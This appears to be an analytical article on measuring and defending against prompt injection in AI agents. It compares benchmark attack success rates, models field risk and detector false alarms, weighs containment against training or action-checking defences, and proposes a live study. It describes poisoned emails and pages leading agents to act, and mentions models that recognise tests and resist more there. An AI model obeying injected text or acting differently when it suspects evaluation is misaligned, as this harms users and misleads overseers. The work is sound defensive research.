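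A score can go out of date when the developer updates the model, and an update can improve one score while making another worse. Claude Opus 5 resisted the Gray Swan attacks better than Opus 4.8, but in Edelman and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 carried out more of the requests in fake user messages. A company that tested its agent in spring can't assume the result still holds in autumn, even if its own software hasn't changed.

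Some recent models also suspect more often that they are being tested, and obviously artificial benchmark data may add to this suspicion. AgentDojo represents websites as a line or two of plain text, while AgentDyn uses realistic web pages and GitHub's real email address. More realistic data should make a test harder to recognise, but its effect on the ASR is unknown.

### A field estimate in invented numbers

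A company could try to estimate its risk by multiplying three numbers:

successful injections = items read × share poisoned × success rate per poisoned item

Suppose 1,000 employees each have an agent that reads 100 outside items a day, such as emails and web pages. Over 250 working days, the agents read 25 million items. The table gives the expected number of successful injections per year.

| Share of items poisoned | Success rate 0.1% | Success rate 0.5% | Success rate 5% |
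|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.125 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 | 125 | 1,250 |

At a success rate of 0.5%, the company could expect anywhere from one successful injection every 80 years to 125 a year, depending on the share of poisoned items. The success rates in the table differ by a factor of 50, roughly as much as results vary between tests. The shares of poisoned items differ by a factor of 10,000, and nobody has the data to narrow that range. The web scans don't help much because they cover public pages and miss email.

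The share will also change, because criminals will plant more injections if they start to make money from them and fewer if most agents resist. A good defence could therefore reduce the number of attacks as well as their success rate, and a company with valuable accounts could face far more attacks than average.

Using a competition's ASR as the success rate in this calculation would be a mistake, because every attempt in the Arena reached an agent that was doing a suitable task with the right tools. In an office, a poisoned item has to get through several stages. Suppose 60% of poisoned emails get past the filter, 10% of those reach an agent that has the tools the attacker needs, the model obeys 3% of the time, and the remaining safeguards fail half the time. The success rate is then 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.09%, and using 3% instead would overstate the risk 33-fold.

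The error can also go the other way. If the attacker has refined the injection until the model obeys it 60% of the time, the success rate in the same office is 1.8%, which is 20 times as high.

The estimate is also an average. If an attacker sends the same email to all 1,000 employees, a success rate of 0.5% would mean five victims on average. But their agents run the same model and read the same text, so the real number might be zero or several hundred.

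The share of poisoned items also determines whether a detector is usable. Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of the small model Qwen3-8B, and it caught 97.4% of hijacked runs while wrongly flagging 5% of normal ones. If a detector with the same error rates screened the company's 25 million items, of which 250 were poisoned, it would catch about 243 of them and raise 1.25 million false alarms, or more than 5,000 for every attack it caught. This problem was not visible in the laboratory test because hijacked runs made up a large part of the data.

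### Eliminating injection or containing it

David C argues that companies should plan to contain injection, since models don't separate instructions from data. He advises companies to be wary of any product that claims to stop injection, and to use ordinary software to limit what an agent can do. He also recommends that an agent reading text from someone have no more privileges than that person. If the remaining risk is still too high, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

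His concern also comes from the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites. It took a decade of breaches before safer defaults became common. He fears that companies are now building language models into most of their software in the same way.

Academic researchers mostly agree that models will remain fallible, but they disagree about where to put the effort. Li and colleagues think that training the model may be the more practical approach, because Meta SecAlign was the only defence on AgentDyn with both a fairly low attack success rate and a usable agent. Its attack success rate was still higher than that of most system-level defences, and part of its advantage may come from the tests' use of fixed attacks, which trained models resist best.

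*APEX* (2026) argues for checking actions instead, on the grounds that an injection does no outside harm until the agent acts or releases an answer. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the defence lists the actions the user's request permits and the sources each detail may come from. It then refuses any call it can't reconstruct from that list and the record of the run. It also plants decoy values in the text the agent reads. If a decoy appears in a proposed call, the agent must have used information the task didn't allow.

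The paper reports an attack success rate of 0% on five of six benchmarks and 0.56% on the sixth. Its guarantee depends on the list correctly reflecting what the user wanted, and it does not cover some harms. For example, if a user asks the agent to answer an email using earlier messages in the thread, an attacker who wrote one of those messages can influence the answer without causing a forbidden action.

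This gap explains much of the disagreement about whether a complete fix is possible. A company can reliably prevent a particular action, for example by removing the agent's access to payments. But when an agent's job is to use what strangers write, the company can't prevent every harmful influence, because the user wants some of that text to affect what the agent does.

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models against injections and add safeguards outside the model, but their own scores show that some injections still succeed. Some of the Gray Swan attacks worked against both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Attack success rates have fallen a great deal from one model to the next, which is a fair reason not to treat the problem as hopeless. But an agent that reads 100 outside items a day gives attackers many chances, and David C's advice to limit the damage would still apply if success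 rates fell to a tenth of their present level.

### A study that could measure carry-over

Researchers could measure how well test results carry over by planting the same injections in a test environment and in a live system. A company would have to agree to this, and its employees would need to know that tests might happen, though not when. The injections would instruct the agent to take harmless actions that are easy to record, such as fetching a page from the researchers' server.

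For each injection, the researchers would log how far it got:

1. The text arrived in the mailbox, file or page.
2. The agent read it.
3. The model tried to do what it said.
4. The software blocked the action, allowed it or asked a person.
5. The person approved or refused.
6. The action took effect.

Without the second entry, an agent that never opened the email would look the same as one that read it and resisted. In Rashidi's experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tools in 54 of 120 runs. The later entries would show whether the model, the software or the people caused a difference between laboratory and office results.

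To learn why resistance in the laboratory differs from resistance in deployment, researchers would need to run each task in an artificial setting, in a realistic copy of an office and in the office itself. If the model resisted attacks more often in the artificial setting than in the copy, it might be recognising the test. A difference in resistance between the copy and the real office would suggest that the copy had left something out, such as years of old email or a distracted employee.

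Gray Swan has tried a method between a benchmark and a live test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it took 85 recorded runs of real coding and personal agents and replayed each one from a point where an outsider could have planted text, using injections written by an attacker model called Shade. This keeps the messy context of real work without putting anyone at risk. However, the tested model continues from another model's steps, which can make it behave oddly, and a replay can't include the user's reaction. Shade had also been trained against Claude models, so comparisons between developers may be unfair.

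A live study would have to be large, because success rates are now low. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 2% success rate in the office and a 4% rate in the test, researchers would need agents to read about 1,140 injections in each setting. If agents read only a third of the injections planted, researchers would have to plant about 3,400 in each. They would need even more if many of the injections shared the same wording or task.

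The study would also have to cover several products and include attackers who revise their injections. If the live rate were about a third of the test rate for every product, buyers could use test scores to predict their own risk. But if it were a tenth of the test rate for one product and three times the test rate for another, they couldn't rely on the scores to choose between products. The study still wouldn't measure what share of ordinary items is poisoned. To measure that, companies would have to search their logs of what their agents read and share the counts.
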